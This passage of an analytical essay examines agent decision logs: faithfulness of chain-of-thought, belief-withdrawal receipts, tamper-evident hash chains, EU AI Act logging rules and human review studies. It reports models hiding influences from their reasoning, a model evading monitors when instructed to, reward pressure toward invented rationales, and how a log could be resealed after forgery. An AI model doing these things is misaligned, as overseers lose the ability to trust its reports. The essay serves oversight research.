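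For each merge or summary, the model had to write a "receipt" in the same call. A receipt lists one or more sets of source statements, each presented as enough on its own to support the resulting item. As with de Kleer's labels, the item should be kept if a source statement is deleted, as long as one set is still intact.

PolyGraph, Choudhary's system, checks these predictions by deleting the sources and showing the model only the surviving evidence. It presents the item as the model's earlier conclusion and asks five times whether the model would still reach it. The item counts as standing if four or five answers are positive, as gone if none or one is, and as undecided if two or three are. Five answers give only a rough verdict, because an item that the model would reach half the time has a 19% chance of counting as standing and the same chance of counting as gone.

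Choudhary made two deletions. One removed the 61 retracted papers, and the other removed every statement that used one type of relation, as if someone had found that relation unsound. The percentages below exclude undecided items.

| Items and deletion | Items decided | Receipt correct | Wrongly kept | Wrongly dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges, retracted papers | 19 | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| Merges, unsound relation | 26 | 85% | 12% | 4% |
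| Summaries, retracted papers | 6 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Summaries, unsound relation | 22 | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| Single sentences, retracted papers | 61 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Single sentences, unsound relation | 121 | 88% | 4% | 8% |

Every error in the summary receipts, and most of those in the merge receipts, kept an item that should have been removed. This is the more dangerous kind of error, because the store keeps supplying the item without warning. In the data job, the same error would be a claim that the successful login alone establishes H3. The program would then keep H3 after the agent withdrew the disk reading.

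The summary figures come from very few cases (the 33% is two out of six), so Choudhary ran ten more random deletions. In these, the receipts wrongly kept 41% of 109 summaries and 18% of 238 merges. Summary receipts were still clearly worse, but by less than the first results suggested. The error rate also depends on the model. When Claude Opus 5.5 built the graph, its receipts wrongly kept 8% of summaries after the first kind of deletion and 50% after the second.

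Much of the problem came from the format. The prompt asked what each sentence of a summary rested on, but the system stored the answers as one list and treated each set of evidence in it as enough to support the whole summary, so evidence for one sentence could keep all the others in the summary. With a separate receipt for each sentence, agreement rose to 100% and 88%, and the system could delete individual sentences. It kept at least part of 33 of the 35 affected summaries.

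The model also wrote more and shorter sentences when each one needed its own receipt, producing 857 of about 7 words instead of 181 of about 16. Some of the improvement may therefore come from simpler claims, which are easier to justify. For a decision log, the result supports listing the evidence for each belief separately, as the rollback entry D-014 does, rather than giving one list for the whole decision.

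Even the flawed receipts were far better than none. When the system deleted only the facts taken directly from withdrawn sources, as current products do, 28% of test searches after the first deletion and 37% after the second still returned something that should have been deleted. Following all the receipts cut this to 0.8% and 2.1%. Ignoring the receipts for summaries and deleting every affected summary cut it further, to 0.4% and 0.8%. Choudhary estimates that the receipts made up about a quarter of the text the model produced for the graph and cost about $0.30.

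### Why rebuilding the store can't replace the audit

The model doesn't build the same graph twice, so rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers and comparing the two versions isn't a reliable test. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248. The second figure is probably smaller because that build could reuse stored answers wherever the model's input was unchanged. The two builds from identical abstracts had no summaries in common, so comparing summaries couldn't show the effect of removing the papers.

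Restarting a whole agent run would have the same problem, so the test has to repeat a single decision with everything else fixed. Choudhary also concludes that the model must write the receipt when it creates the item, because nothing done later can recover what that output relied on.

### "The model would still say it" and "the sources support it"

The audit checks whether the model would still reach an item, but the model might do so from what it learned in training. Suppose a withdrawn paper was the only source in the store for the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. The model would still reach that conclusion, so the item would stand with no source to support it. In experiments by Zhang and Li, Claude agents kept most of their confidence in the original answer after losing the evidence for it, which shows how common this can be.

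This is acceptable if the aim is to reproduce the graph the model would have built without the paper, but not if someone has a legal right to have their data erased or if readers assume that every item has a source. When Choudhary asked the question without revealing the model's earlier conclusion, the model accepted even more merges, apparently because the names looked similar or it had already learned the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with more than 90% of the original verdicts, but it has probably learned many of the same things. Comparing the items with the surviving sources could settle the matter, but nobody has done this yet.

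The audit also can't detect faults in the harness. During the study, the harness stored a usage-limit message as the model's answer to 1,123 prompts. An audit of the model's reasons would have treated decisions based on that message like any others.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

PolyGraph tests the evidence that a model cites. To find influences that a model doesn't mention, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably changed its choice, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

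Researchers at Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that experiment Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

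These higher figures don't show that models have become more faithful, because DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Classifying the same cases by another method gave 82.6% overall and raised the figure for hints that quoted a professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%.

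One hint was a statement that the model had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation. Models acknowledged this influence only 35.5% of the time, the lowest rate for any hint that Young could score this way. An agent that reads "H3: accepted, 0.9" in its own record sees a similar message. It might rely on that verdict and then write what looks like a fresh argument from the disk reading and the password. The comparison isn't exact, because the hint was a false statement in a quiz, while an agent is supposed to use its record.

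A keyword search also found that models mentioned hints in about 87.5% of their working texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select an answer, so it had little reason to explain its choice. Still, an agent writes a log entry for a reader, as it does a final answer, so the entry may also omit an influence that appears in the working text. If the harness stores both the entry and the working text, people can compare them.

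*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) comes closer to a decision log because it compares models' rationales with what changes their decisions. When the experiment raised a probability in the scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92–97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. The increase may sometimes have been too small to change a sensible decision, so this doesn't prove the probability was irrelevant. But some rationales in the study also omitted factors that did affect the decision.

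In the first stage of that study, 92% to 100% of each model's rationales fell under the label "expected value". The label didn't help predict what would change a model's decision. A log full of such reasons wouldn't help either, even if they were all true.

### Does the action follow the written reasoning?

Experiments that alter a model's reasoning show that it can strongly affect what the model does. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, in a simulated file system. Each model had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. The researchers made pairs of situations that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped the model's reasoning between the two situations in each pair.

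The models never moved the locked file when they used their own reasoning. When given reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, about as often as when the file was unlocked. But when Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock, the action changed in just one pair. The models seem to have followed the plan and conclusion in the text more than the fact they were based on. If this holds for log entries, correcting "disk 40% full" in D-014 would have little effect as long as the agent could still read "roll back the release" below it.

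A second experiment used files whose locks had changed since the agent last saw them. Swapping the reasoning again redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B. So even in one small environment, how much the text influenced the agent depended on the model and the situation.

Old reasoning can also cause mistakes. Mouseli and Moayedi kept an agent's earlier notes in its context, including a note, correct when written, that a file was unlocked. They then told the agent that the file was now locked. When Qwen3-8B had to act without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with the notes in context and 10 without them. With both fresh reasoning and the notes, it still moved the file in 21.

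*The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports similar effects for a model navigating a grid. The experiment added a sentence recommending the model's second choice. This always changed the model's preferred move when the model gave the move it eventually made a probability below 0.7, and still did so in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

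In the same study, the preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text explicitly announced a decision, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The second half might therefore look like deliberation even though the choice was already made, but the first half could still have produced that choice.

Some choices may form even before a model starts reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) finds that a model's internal activity at that point reveals whether it will call a tool, and that altering this activity can reverse the choice. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which such early activity predicted whether a model would use a hint as well as a monitor that read the whole chain of thought did.

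These findings are compatible with the swapping experiments. A model may begin with a leaning, write reasoning that expresses it, and then act on that reasoning. Swapping in different reasoning would then change the action, but a reader couldn't tell from the original reasoning where the leaning came from.

An agent that always followed its written reasoning would also act on any errors in it. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes giving agents a plausible but wrong rationale for an action in simulated household tasks. The original model followed it 81.75% of the time, and a version trained to judge actions critically followed it 28.25% of the time. The trained agent is safer if its notes contain an error, but its written reasons may be a poorer guide to its actions, since it can act against them more easily.

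### Are newer models easier to read?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model has lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect what it is doing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card, which calls the decrease "substantial". According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, is less likely to include incriminating information there, and sometimes evaded monitoring when instructed to.

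OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitors. It has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text, and it says Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Monitorability also differs from faithfulness. Reasoning can omit many influences and still reveal misconduct, and Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that unfaithful reasoning can remain highly informative for monitoring. Still, a more capable and better-behaved model can be harder to monitor, as Astra is. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond examining their chains of thought.

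Future models may leave less text to examine. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its processing internally before it writes anything. The safety experts it quotes worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it could set for models with completely opaque reasoning. Such a model might leave no working text to compare with its log entries.

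### What happens when good-looking reasons earn a reward

Developers train many models by scoring their outputs and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the score for an agent's decision is

R = T(*a*) + λ · G(*r*),

where *a* is the action, T its score for completing the task, *r* the written reason, G a grader's opinion of that reason, and λ the weight given to the opinion. Nothing in this formula connects *r* to *a*. The agent can raise G by writing better reasons while it chooses its actions exactly as before.

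In the data job, the agent might earn 1 point if the job runs by 06:00 and another 0.5 for a well-argued entry. An agent that rolls back releases out of habit and admits this earns 1 point. If it acts out of the same habit but writes a detailed argument claiming to have ruled out the alternatives, it earns 1.5. An agent that does rule them out also earns 1.5, but it needs more time and may miss the deadline. Training would favour the invented argument over the honest admission, and the score would not reward a real investigation any more than an invented one.

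The grader could require every command cited in the entry to appear in the event log. This would be an improvement, because the agent would have to run the checks, but it could still roll back the release regardless of the results. Rewarding faithfulness directly would take much more compute, because the developer would have to repeat decisions with altered evidence and score whether the choice changed as the stated reason implied.

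The evidence that this happens in practice is mostly indirect. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on people's ratings may work against faithful explanations, but it doesn't test this. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly says that whoever gives an explanation has an incentive to make it plausible. According to Young's account of the Anthropic experiments, models that learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. That shows training can change what a model does without the change appearing in its reasoning, which is a related but different effect.

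Prompting can also make explanations look better while making them less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models explain a decision by editing the input to reverse that decision. Larger models were more faithful, meaning their edits more often changed their own decisions. Prompting the models with a rationale made their edits smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less likely to change the decision.

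Developers who use decision logs for training or grading can safely score details that a program can check, such as whether the agent ran the commands it cites and whether the result it predicted occurred. It seems wiser to leave the written reasons unscored and to set aside some logs for audits that never influence training. Selecting training examples for their tidy logs would create the same pressure as scoring the logs, because the model would learn to imitate the tidiness. The drawback of leaving reasons unscored is that they may become careless or very short.

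### Using an entry without trusting it

Defenders of decision logs can reply that even an unfaithful entry is a dated claim that people can compare with the action beside it. In three of the grid-world cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still chose to move that way. Anyone comparing the two would notice the problem without knowing its cause. The Epistemic Agent checks each declared action type against the command, and that check also works whether or not the stated reason is faithful.

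Entry D-014 allows several such comparisons. Besides comparing the machine names, the harness can check whether the job finished at 03:30 as predicted and, if the job fails again, whether the agent reopened its decision as the entry requires.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make such comparisons throughout a run. The system splits the task into requirements and checks, for each one, whether the agent's next action treats it as settled, whether the agent's own text supports that, and whether any tool output does. Each positive finding must point to a specific place in the trajectory, and an ordinary program then labels any mismatch.

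The data job shows a limit of this approach. When the agent rolls back the release, it treats the cause as known. The agent has written that the cause is H3, but no tool output establishes this. Vineis and colleagues would label the case "self grounded" and count it among those in which behaviour and evidence agree. Anyone looking for unsupported beliefs would have to treat that label as a warning.

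Comparing an entry with the event log can't reveal an influence that the agent never mentioned. If the agent rolled back the release because of the note about last month but left that out, its entry could still match the log in every detail. A pattern over many nights might reveal the influence. For example, in D-014 the agent rejects waiting for the engineer because the data is due at 06:00. If it also refuses to wait on nights without a deadline, the deadline probably isn't the real reason. But those nights may differ in other ways, so the pattern is weaker evidence than an experiment.

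The reply also doesn't help much with withdrawing beliefs. A program deciding which beliefs to withdraw along with the disk reading has to rely on the agent's claim about what H3 depends on. The event log can't confirm that claim, although people can find a false statement about the past by comparing the entry with other records. For decisions that matter, the harness should therefore save the exact context, model version and settings with the entry, so that someone can later change the disk reading and rerun the decision. This works only while the model remains available.

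## How is a record kept complete and unaltered, and what does the law require?

Comparing an agent's stated reasons with the event log is useful only if the log is complete and unaltered. Linking the entries with cryptographic hashes exposes most edits, but detecting a log that has been cut short or completely rewritten requires an outside witness. European law will require less than this from December 2027, when high-risk AI systems will have to log events but not the reasons for their decisions.

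### Three entries in a hash chain

The simplest protection is append-only storage, but it works only as long as its administrators don't change its settings. A hash chain lets anyone with a copy of the log detect many changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

A hash function turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, even a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text that matches a given fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint covers an entry together with the fingerprint before it:

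h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁), h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂).

The table shows three entries from the data job, with invented four-character fingerprints. The usual function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint, stored in the entry | Fingerprint of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00, data job fails on batch-03 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Disk command on batch-08: 40% full | 7c1e | b04d |
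| 3 | 02:40:12, rollback on batch-03 finishes without error | b04d | 19fa |

Suppose someone wants to hide that the disk reading came from the wrong machine, and changes "batch-08" to "batch-03" in entry 2. A program that checks the log now computes 52c8 for that entry, but entry 3 still contains b04d. The mismatch shows that someone has changed the log, but not what the original text was.

The chain doesn't expose every change. If someone deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still match, but the log no longer shows the rollback. A forger can also edit entry 2, write its new fingerprint, 52c8, into entry 3, and compute a new fingerprint for entry 3, say e663, so that every link matches again. Sharif (2026), who proposes a log format for agents in *Agent Audit Trail*, puts this resealing at about 0.11 milliseconds per entry, so a forger could reseal a day's log of 10,000 entries in about a second.

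Digital signatures make resealing harder. The harness signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone with access only to the storage can't sign altered entries, but the company that runs the harness usually holds the secret key and can. Signatures don't reveal a missing last entry either, because the signatures on the remaining entries are still valid.

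### The outside witness

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that keeps a hash-chained log of an agent's actions, and explains how to close this gap. A witness outside the operator's control periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. For the data job, these are 3 and 19fa. If someone deletes the last entry, the log has only two entries. If someone reseals the chain, the log still has three entries, but the last fingerprint is e663 instead of 19fa. After the log grows to 500 entries, a checker can still compute the third entry's fingerprint and compare it with the witness's copy.

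A witness that the operator runs proves nothing to a customer. Kuan hopes to fund his work by running a witness service, so he has an interest in recommending one, but the argument doesn't depend on him being the provider.

The protection starts only when the witness stores its numbers. If it does so on the hour, the operator has 20 minutes after the rollback at 02:40 to rewrite the log, and at 03:00 the witness will store the fingerprint of the forged version. Storing the numbers more often shortens this window. The witness also has no copy of the entries, so it can't restore what the forger removed. Sharif recommends keeping a second, append-only copy that someone other than the agent's operator controls, and comparing the two copies hourly or daily. Sharif estimates that 10,000 entries take up only 10 to 20 megabytes, so storage is probably a smaller concern than trusting an outsider with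 the contents.

A witness or a second copy doesn't help with events that were never logged. Kuan points out that after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

In Sharif's format, each session should end with a closing record that gives the number of records and a combined fingerprint. If the closing record is missing, the agent may have crashed or someone may have cut off the end of the log. Monitoring software is then supposed to add a closing record that reports a crash. A forger could add the same record after deleting the rollback, which is another reason to store the count elsewhere.

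### The harness records events and the agent supplies reasons

The harness should write the event log because it runs every tool call and doesn't rely on the agent's account of what happened. An agent may forget an action, describe it wrongly or leave it out deliberately. The log also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. If the agent can run shell commands on the machine that stores the file, it may be able to edit entries the harness wrote.

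Sharif's draft lets agents write their own records at the lowest two of five trust levels. Above that, it recommends a separate component with its own signing key, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through. Sharif argues that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter records, but the same company often runs both the agent and the gateway, and it may have a strong incentive after an accident. So even when a separate component protects the log from the agent, the outside witness is needed to protect it from the company.

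The harness can't record why the agent acted, because it sees the rollback command but not the reasoning that led to it. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) shows how much a program can record without the agent's help. In its design, agents can only propose changes, and a supervising program checks each proposal against fixed rules. Suppose the budget is $100,000, and one agent proposes spending $45,000 and another $60,000. The supervisor accepts one proposal and rejects the other, then records in a ledger which rule the rejected one would have broken. Only the supervisor can write to the ledger, and Sterling proves that each of its decisions produces exactly one entry. The proof covers the design, and Sterling warns that real software has bugs.

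The recorded reason for the refusal is reliable because the supervisor applied an explicit rule. But the rule doesn't explain why the second agent tried to spend $60,000. Only that agent can supply a reason, and that reason may not be the real one.

A harness can combine the two kinds of information by adding the agent's entry to the chain before running the command. If a witness stores the fingerprint soon afterwards, a reader can be confident that nobody has changed the entry's explanation since. The chain still provides no evidence that the explanation was faithful when the agent wrote it.

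### Two proposals for a common format

Sharif's format is an Internet-Draft, a document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026), another draft from the same month, August 2026, proposes a different approach. Internet-Drafts are proposals, not standards. They expire after six months at most, and the IETF asks readers to cite them only as work in progress. The "Standards Track" label on Sharif's draft refers to its intended status.

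In the August version, Sharif mainly adds rules on when records are written. Under the previous version, a company could write every record after the event and still comply, so its log was no evidence that a check had ever stopped anything. Each record must now show whether the harness wrote it before, during or after the action. When an agent's decision ends in a refusal or a handover to a person, the harness must write the record first. For systems that the EU classes as high-risk, any payment, delegation or change to an outside system needs a record of the permission beforehand and normally another of the result.

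A refusal can include one or more of the nine reason codes defined in the draft. One code means that the agent lacks the necessary permission, and another means that the request repeats an earlier one. Records can also carry a timestamp from an outside authority, so that a company can't backdate them by changing its own clock. Each timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds to obtain, and Sharif recommends requesting them in batches.

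A record's declared time of writing doesn't prove when it was written, as the draft's own example of a £500 payment shows. One record in the example is marked as written before a sanctions check but gives the check's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known beforehand. This is probably a slip, but software that follows the draft's validation rules would accept the record.

B explains why a hash chain can't establish that permission came before an action. The chain fixes the order of the entries it contains, but the action takes place outside it. Even if the harness's log and the deployment server's log both describe the same rollback, they don't establish that the permission came first.

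B's solution is to make the action depend on something that didn't exist before the decision. In the data job, the harness could create a random code when it permits the rollback, and the deployment server could refuse to act without that code. If the server also writes the code in its own log, the log shows that the rollback came after the permission, even if the clocks are wrong. The code should work only once, so that one permission can't cover many rollbacks. It should also expire, or the agent could use it at 05:00 after learning that the disk reading was wrong. Trusted timestamps on both sides are an alternative. Without either, B requires a note in the record that the evidence doesn't establish the order.

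B also records the decision to allow or refuse an action, without waiting for the action. If the harness permitted the rollback and the agent crashed before running it, a log of completed actions would contain nothing. A reader couldn't tell whether the agent had permission, never asked for it or acted without leaving a record. B's log would contain a signed permission and, if nobody used it in time, an entry for its expiry.

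The same approach applies to waiting. If the agent starts waiting for the on-call engineer, it logs an entry, and later silence is taken to mean that it is still waiting. B concedes that a stalled agent would look the same as a working one.

Deadlines need a stated rule as well. In entry D-014, which records the rollback, the agent predicts that the job will finish by 03:30 but doesn't explain how it chose that time. Under B's proposal, the agent might write "twice the expected 25 minutes", and a reader could judge whether that was reasonable.

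| | Sharif's draft | B's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What produces a record | Tool calls, decisions, delegations, errors and other events | Each decision to permit or refuse, and each state that others may need to know about |
| Refusals | Recorded beforehand, with optional reason codes | Signed, like permissions |
| Permitted actions that never happen | A permission with no matching result, if the harness recorded the permission | A signed permission, with an entry if it expires |
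| Evidence that permission came first | The declared time of writing and an optional outside timestamp | A one-time code or timestamps on both sides |
| The agent's reasoning | A fingerprint of the text | Not covered |

Neither format could replace a decision log. Sharif's format would keep only D-014's decision type, confidence, number of alternatives and a fingerprint of the reasoning. If the original text were stored elsewhere, a reader could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed it. But the record alone wouldn't show that the agent had considered freeing disk space, or that H3 (a changed file format) was its reason for the rollback.

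### Erasing personal data from a permanent record

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have data about them erased, with exceptions such as data that another law requires the holder to keep. Deleting a customer's name from one entry in a hash chain breaks the link to the next entry, as a forgery would.

Sharif's format avoids much of the problem by keeping raw inputs and outputs in a separate store, with only their fingerprints in the chain. The operator can then delete the data without changing the log. If an entry itself must be deleted, the operator replaces it with a "tombstone", which contains the original entry's identifier, time, fingerprint and link to the previous entry, along with the date and reason for the deletion. A checker can then confirm that the fingerprint matches the one stored in the next entry.

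That arrangement leaves the tombstone's text unprotected, because the next entry matches the fingerprint of the original. An operator could delete the embarrassing disk reading and cite a privacy request. A reader would notice the deletion but couldn't check the reason from the log alone. The draft also keeps the original signature, which no longer matches the shortened entry.

A fingerprint can sometimes reveal the data it replaced, because a person can guess the original, compute the guess's fingerprint and compare the two. Sharif says that nobody can reverse a fingerprint, but this method doesn't require reversing it. If the rest of the text is known, a computer that tries a million numbers a second could test all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in under three hours and find the right one. One remedy is to add a long random value to the text before computing the fingerprint,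 store that value with the text, and delete both together. Sharif recognises that hashed records can still contain personal data, and requires companies to find them when someone asks for erasure.

Personal data is harder to remove from decision logs than from event logs because the agent can mention a person anywhere in its reasons. Halo-record removes it by looking for common patterns, which works for email addresses but would probably miss a description such as "the nurse who complained on Tuesday". The agent could refer to people by code numbers, with the names stored in a separate table. Erasing evidence can also leave behind conclusions that the agent drew from it, and the operator needs the links between beliefs to find those conclusions.

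### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's main record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, that EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. The agent that repairs a data job would probably fall into neither group.

| Article | What it requires | High-risk systems covered | Minimum period | Applies from |
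|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Ability to log events automatically | All | None for keeping the logs | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 26 | Users of the system keep its logs | All | Six months | Same dates |
| 86 | Explanation to an affected person | Annex III, except critical infrastructure | None | 2 August 2026 |

[Editor: Article 19 still to be supplied here.]

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and major changes, monitoring the system after its sale, or monitoring its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those records must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people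 who verified the result. The article does not mention reasons, alternatives or confidence.

For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as the aai-institute's *Record keeping* guide points out. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI systems work together, ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't meet the requirement, because they don't capture the unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight behind many serious failures. This interpretation isn't a ruling, but it would bring the required log closer to a decision log.

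Article 26 covers organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws can change this period, including data protection law, which is specifically mentioned in the article, so a company can't assume that the six-month rule overrides every request for erasure.

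Article 86 comes closest to requiring reasons. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a right to an explanation for a person affected by a decision that a deployer based on a system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant might use this right if a recruiter had relied on a software-written summary. The article doesn't require the company to keep a decision log, though the company would have trouble explaining the decision without some record of what the recruiter saw. It also doesn't require the model's internal reasoning, and repeating the model's own account could mislead the applicant if that account is unfaithful.

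In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 12 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Commission's website still uses the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, so the dates don't appear to have changed since.

The postponement doesn't cover Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right may have little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and it is unclear whether giving an agent a newer model would count. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August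 2030 even without such a change.

The legal claims in Sharif's draft need checking. The draft appeared on 19 August 2026 but still gives that month as the start of the logging duty. It also cites Article 12 for a six-month minimum that the article does not contain, and applies the log contents required for biometric systems to every high-risk system.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970 is the international project on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Sharif's draft describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard for life-cycle processes, which is the subject of ISO/IEC 5338, so its claim to match ISO/IEC 24970 is doubtful. Following a European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only once the EU has listed that standard in its Official Journal. The EU cited the late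 preparation of standards as one reason for the postponement.

Some companies may face demands for better logs before the law applies. Kuan told Help Net Security that AIUC-1, a private standard, now requires logs that reveal tampering, and that insurers have begun to ask about them.

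## Can people find the error from the record?

People seem to judge an agent's work somewhat better when they can read a log of its reasoning, but the evidence comes from a few studies, none of which asked people to find a wrong belief in an hours-long run. Even a complete and unaltered record of the data job helps only if someone notices that the disk reading came from batch-08 while the job runs on batch-03.

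### Reviewing a patch with its debugging log

An early test with people, reported in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (Kang and colleagues, 2023), used AutoSD, a system in which a language model repairs software bugs. The model writes down a hypothesis about the bug, a prediction and an experiment, such as printing a variable at a certain line. The harness runs the experiment and returns the observation, and the model concludes that the hypothesis is supported, rejected or undecided. After at most three rounds, the model writes a patch, a proposed correction to the code. Before this last step, the harness removes rejected hypotheses from the model's input because the patches turned out better without them, but human reviewers can still read those hypotheses.

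Fourteen students and six professional developers took part. Each reviewed six of 12 patches and saw the log for three of the six, chosen at random. Every patch made the failing test pass, but a third were wrong. Reviewers judged seven of the patches more accurately with the log and two less accurately, and they took about as long either way. Five of the seven patches they judged more accurately were for the six bugs from real projects.

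This is encouraging but weak evidence. Only about five people saw each patch with the log and about five without it, so one person's answer could change the accuracy for a patch by 20 percentage points. If the log made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time.

The log misled some reviewers. On one of the two patches where accuracy fell, those who answered wrongly had accepted the model's reasoning without much scrutiny. For another patch, which was faulty, a poor log helped reviewers judge more accurately, though few called it helpful. The model had rejected all its hypotheses and begun to attribute the failure to the test, and the patch it then wrote had little to do with the log.

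When Kang and colleagues let the model invent the results of its experiments, the share of runs that produced a patch passing the tests fell from 73% to 63%. If the model had declared the debugging finished, its patch was 12.4 points more likely to pass when the results were real, but 11 points less likely when they were invented. A confident conclusion in a log is therefore unreliable unless the harness supplied the evidence for it.

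More than half of the students were satisfied with the logs, but only one of the six professionals was. The professionals found them wordy and said the logs didn't connect the bug to what the software was supposed to do, so a reviewer would have to verify everything anyway. The study used models from 2023 and logs of at most three rounds. Current models write better explanations, which could make wrong explanations harder to spot.

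Vineis and colleagues more recently evaluated reports in which every finding points to a place in the trajectory. Participants rated accounts based on these reports as more faithful to the trajectory and more complete than accounts a model wrote directly from the trajectory. But these ratings don't measure whether people catch more mistakes, and some AutoSD reviewers trusted an explanation that led them to the wrong answer.

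### Checking a report against its sources

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent that works on a dataset for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in its final reports cites either a paper or the notebook (a file of code with its results) that produced it.

To measure accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to reproduce each one with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

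| Basis of the statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines results | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The team also clarified some statements that the scientists found unclear and then asked for a definite verdict, so readers of the original reports may have more trouble than these figures suggest.

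The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. This kept their verdicts independent, but the study therefore measured whether the statements were right, not whether the links help a reader find the wrong ones. The links probably help least with interpretations. A reader can open the notebook to look for the fault behind a wrong number, but if Kosmos draws too strong a conclusion from two correct numbers, both links lead to sound evidence, and the reader has to judge whether it supports the conclusion. In the data job, a reader could follow the links from H3 (a changed file format) to the disk reading and the login test and confirm that the agent had run both commands. Even if both had run on the right machine, the reader would still have to consider whether a fourth cause was possible.

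The number of claims also makes errors hard to find. An average report contains three or four accounts of discoveries, each making 25 claims and drawing on eight or nine agent trajectories. At the measured accuracy, 15 to 20 of the claims in a report would be wrong, and nothing would mark them. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert takes two hours to complete one data analysis, so redoing the work behind a single account could take about two working days. They acknowledge that readers can trace every claim but that no automated method reliably determines which claims are accurate, new and important.

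### Naming the step that went wrong

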